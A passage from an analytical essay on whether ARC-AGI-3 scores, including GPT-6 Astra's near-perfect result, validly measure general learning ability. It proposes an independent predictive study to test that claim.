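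The timing supports the ARC Prize Foundation's claim, since scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose before the tools became widespread. But this is a single event, interpreted afterwards. The foundation also says that these models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where answers can be checked automatically during training. If so, ARC-AGI-1 detected a real change but did not measure how broadly the new ability applied.

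ARC Prize is more cautious about ARC-AGI-3, although GPT-6 Astra has almost reached the maximum score using OpenAI's memory features. The foundation calls this meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It says it made clear at launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

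This is a fair limit on what a pass can prove, since no set of 55 games could show that a system can learn every skill a person can. Months before Astra's result, *ARC-AGI-3* also warned that the gap between AI and human-level AGI is "definitionally a moving target" and would require new versions of the test.

However, the same paper says that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence. If scores below 1% in March showed that models were far from that level, a score near 100% should show that at least one is close. If Astra's high score reflects only skill at this kind of game, then the earlier models' low scores reflected only a lack of that skill. The foundation can consistently treat success on the test as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, but it then needs separate evidence that intermediate scores measure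 how close a model is to AGI.

Before launch, ARC Prize also predicted that action efficiency would keep separating people from AI, so that even a system that finished a game might need far more moves than a person. It now says that this remains true of systems that work by brute force but not of leading models. This could be because Astra has more of the general ability to learn than ARC Prize expected, or because the games require less of it.

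ARC-AGI-4 will not by itself settle whether success on ARC-AGI-3 was narrow. Its designers know what current systems are good at and are looking for tasks those systems still cannot do, so a low score would show only that they had found some.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out a procedure for disputes about whether a test is valid. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The claim that Astra learned the hidden games in fewer moves than most of the human testers who completed them depends mainly on the games being new to Astra and the baseline being fair. The claim that Astra is a better learner in general also requires that efficiency in these games predicts efficiency elsewhere.

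Researchers not involved in ARC could test that condition by making a prediction. They would choose several tasks that untrained people learn within an hour, such as an invented card game played in words or an unfamiliar piece of software. Before seeing any results, they would predict that systems with higher ARC-AGI-3 scores will learn the tasks in fewer steps. The scores would have to predict this better than the systems' size and knowledge-test results do, because otherwise they might only reflect scale. With about 30 unrelated systems, a true correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant roughly four times out of five. The systems' ARC-AGI-3 scores would also need to vary widely, so the researchers should use a harness on which the best systems don't all score close to 100%.

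People should take the same tasks, because the human data from ARC-AGI-3 show who finished the games, not whether those players learn other things quickly. If ARC-AGI-3 scores predicted learning in people but not in AI systems, the test would be valid only for people. If they predicted learning in both, Astra's score would be good evidence of a broad ability to learn. If they predicted learning in neither, the test would measure little beyond skill at similar games.
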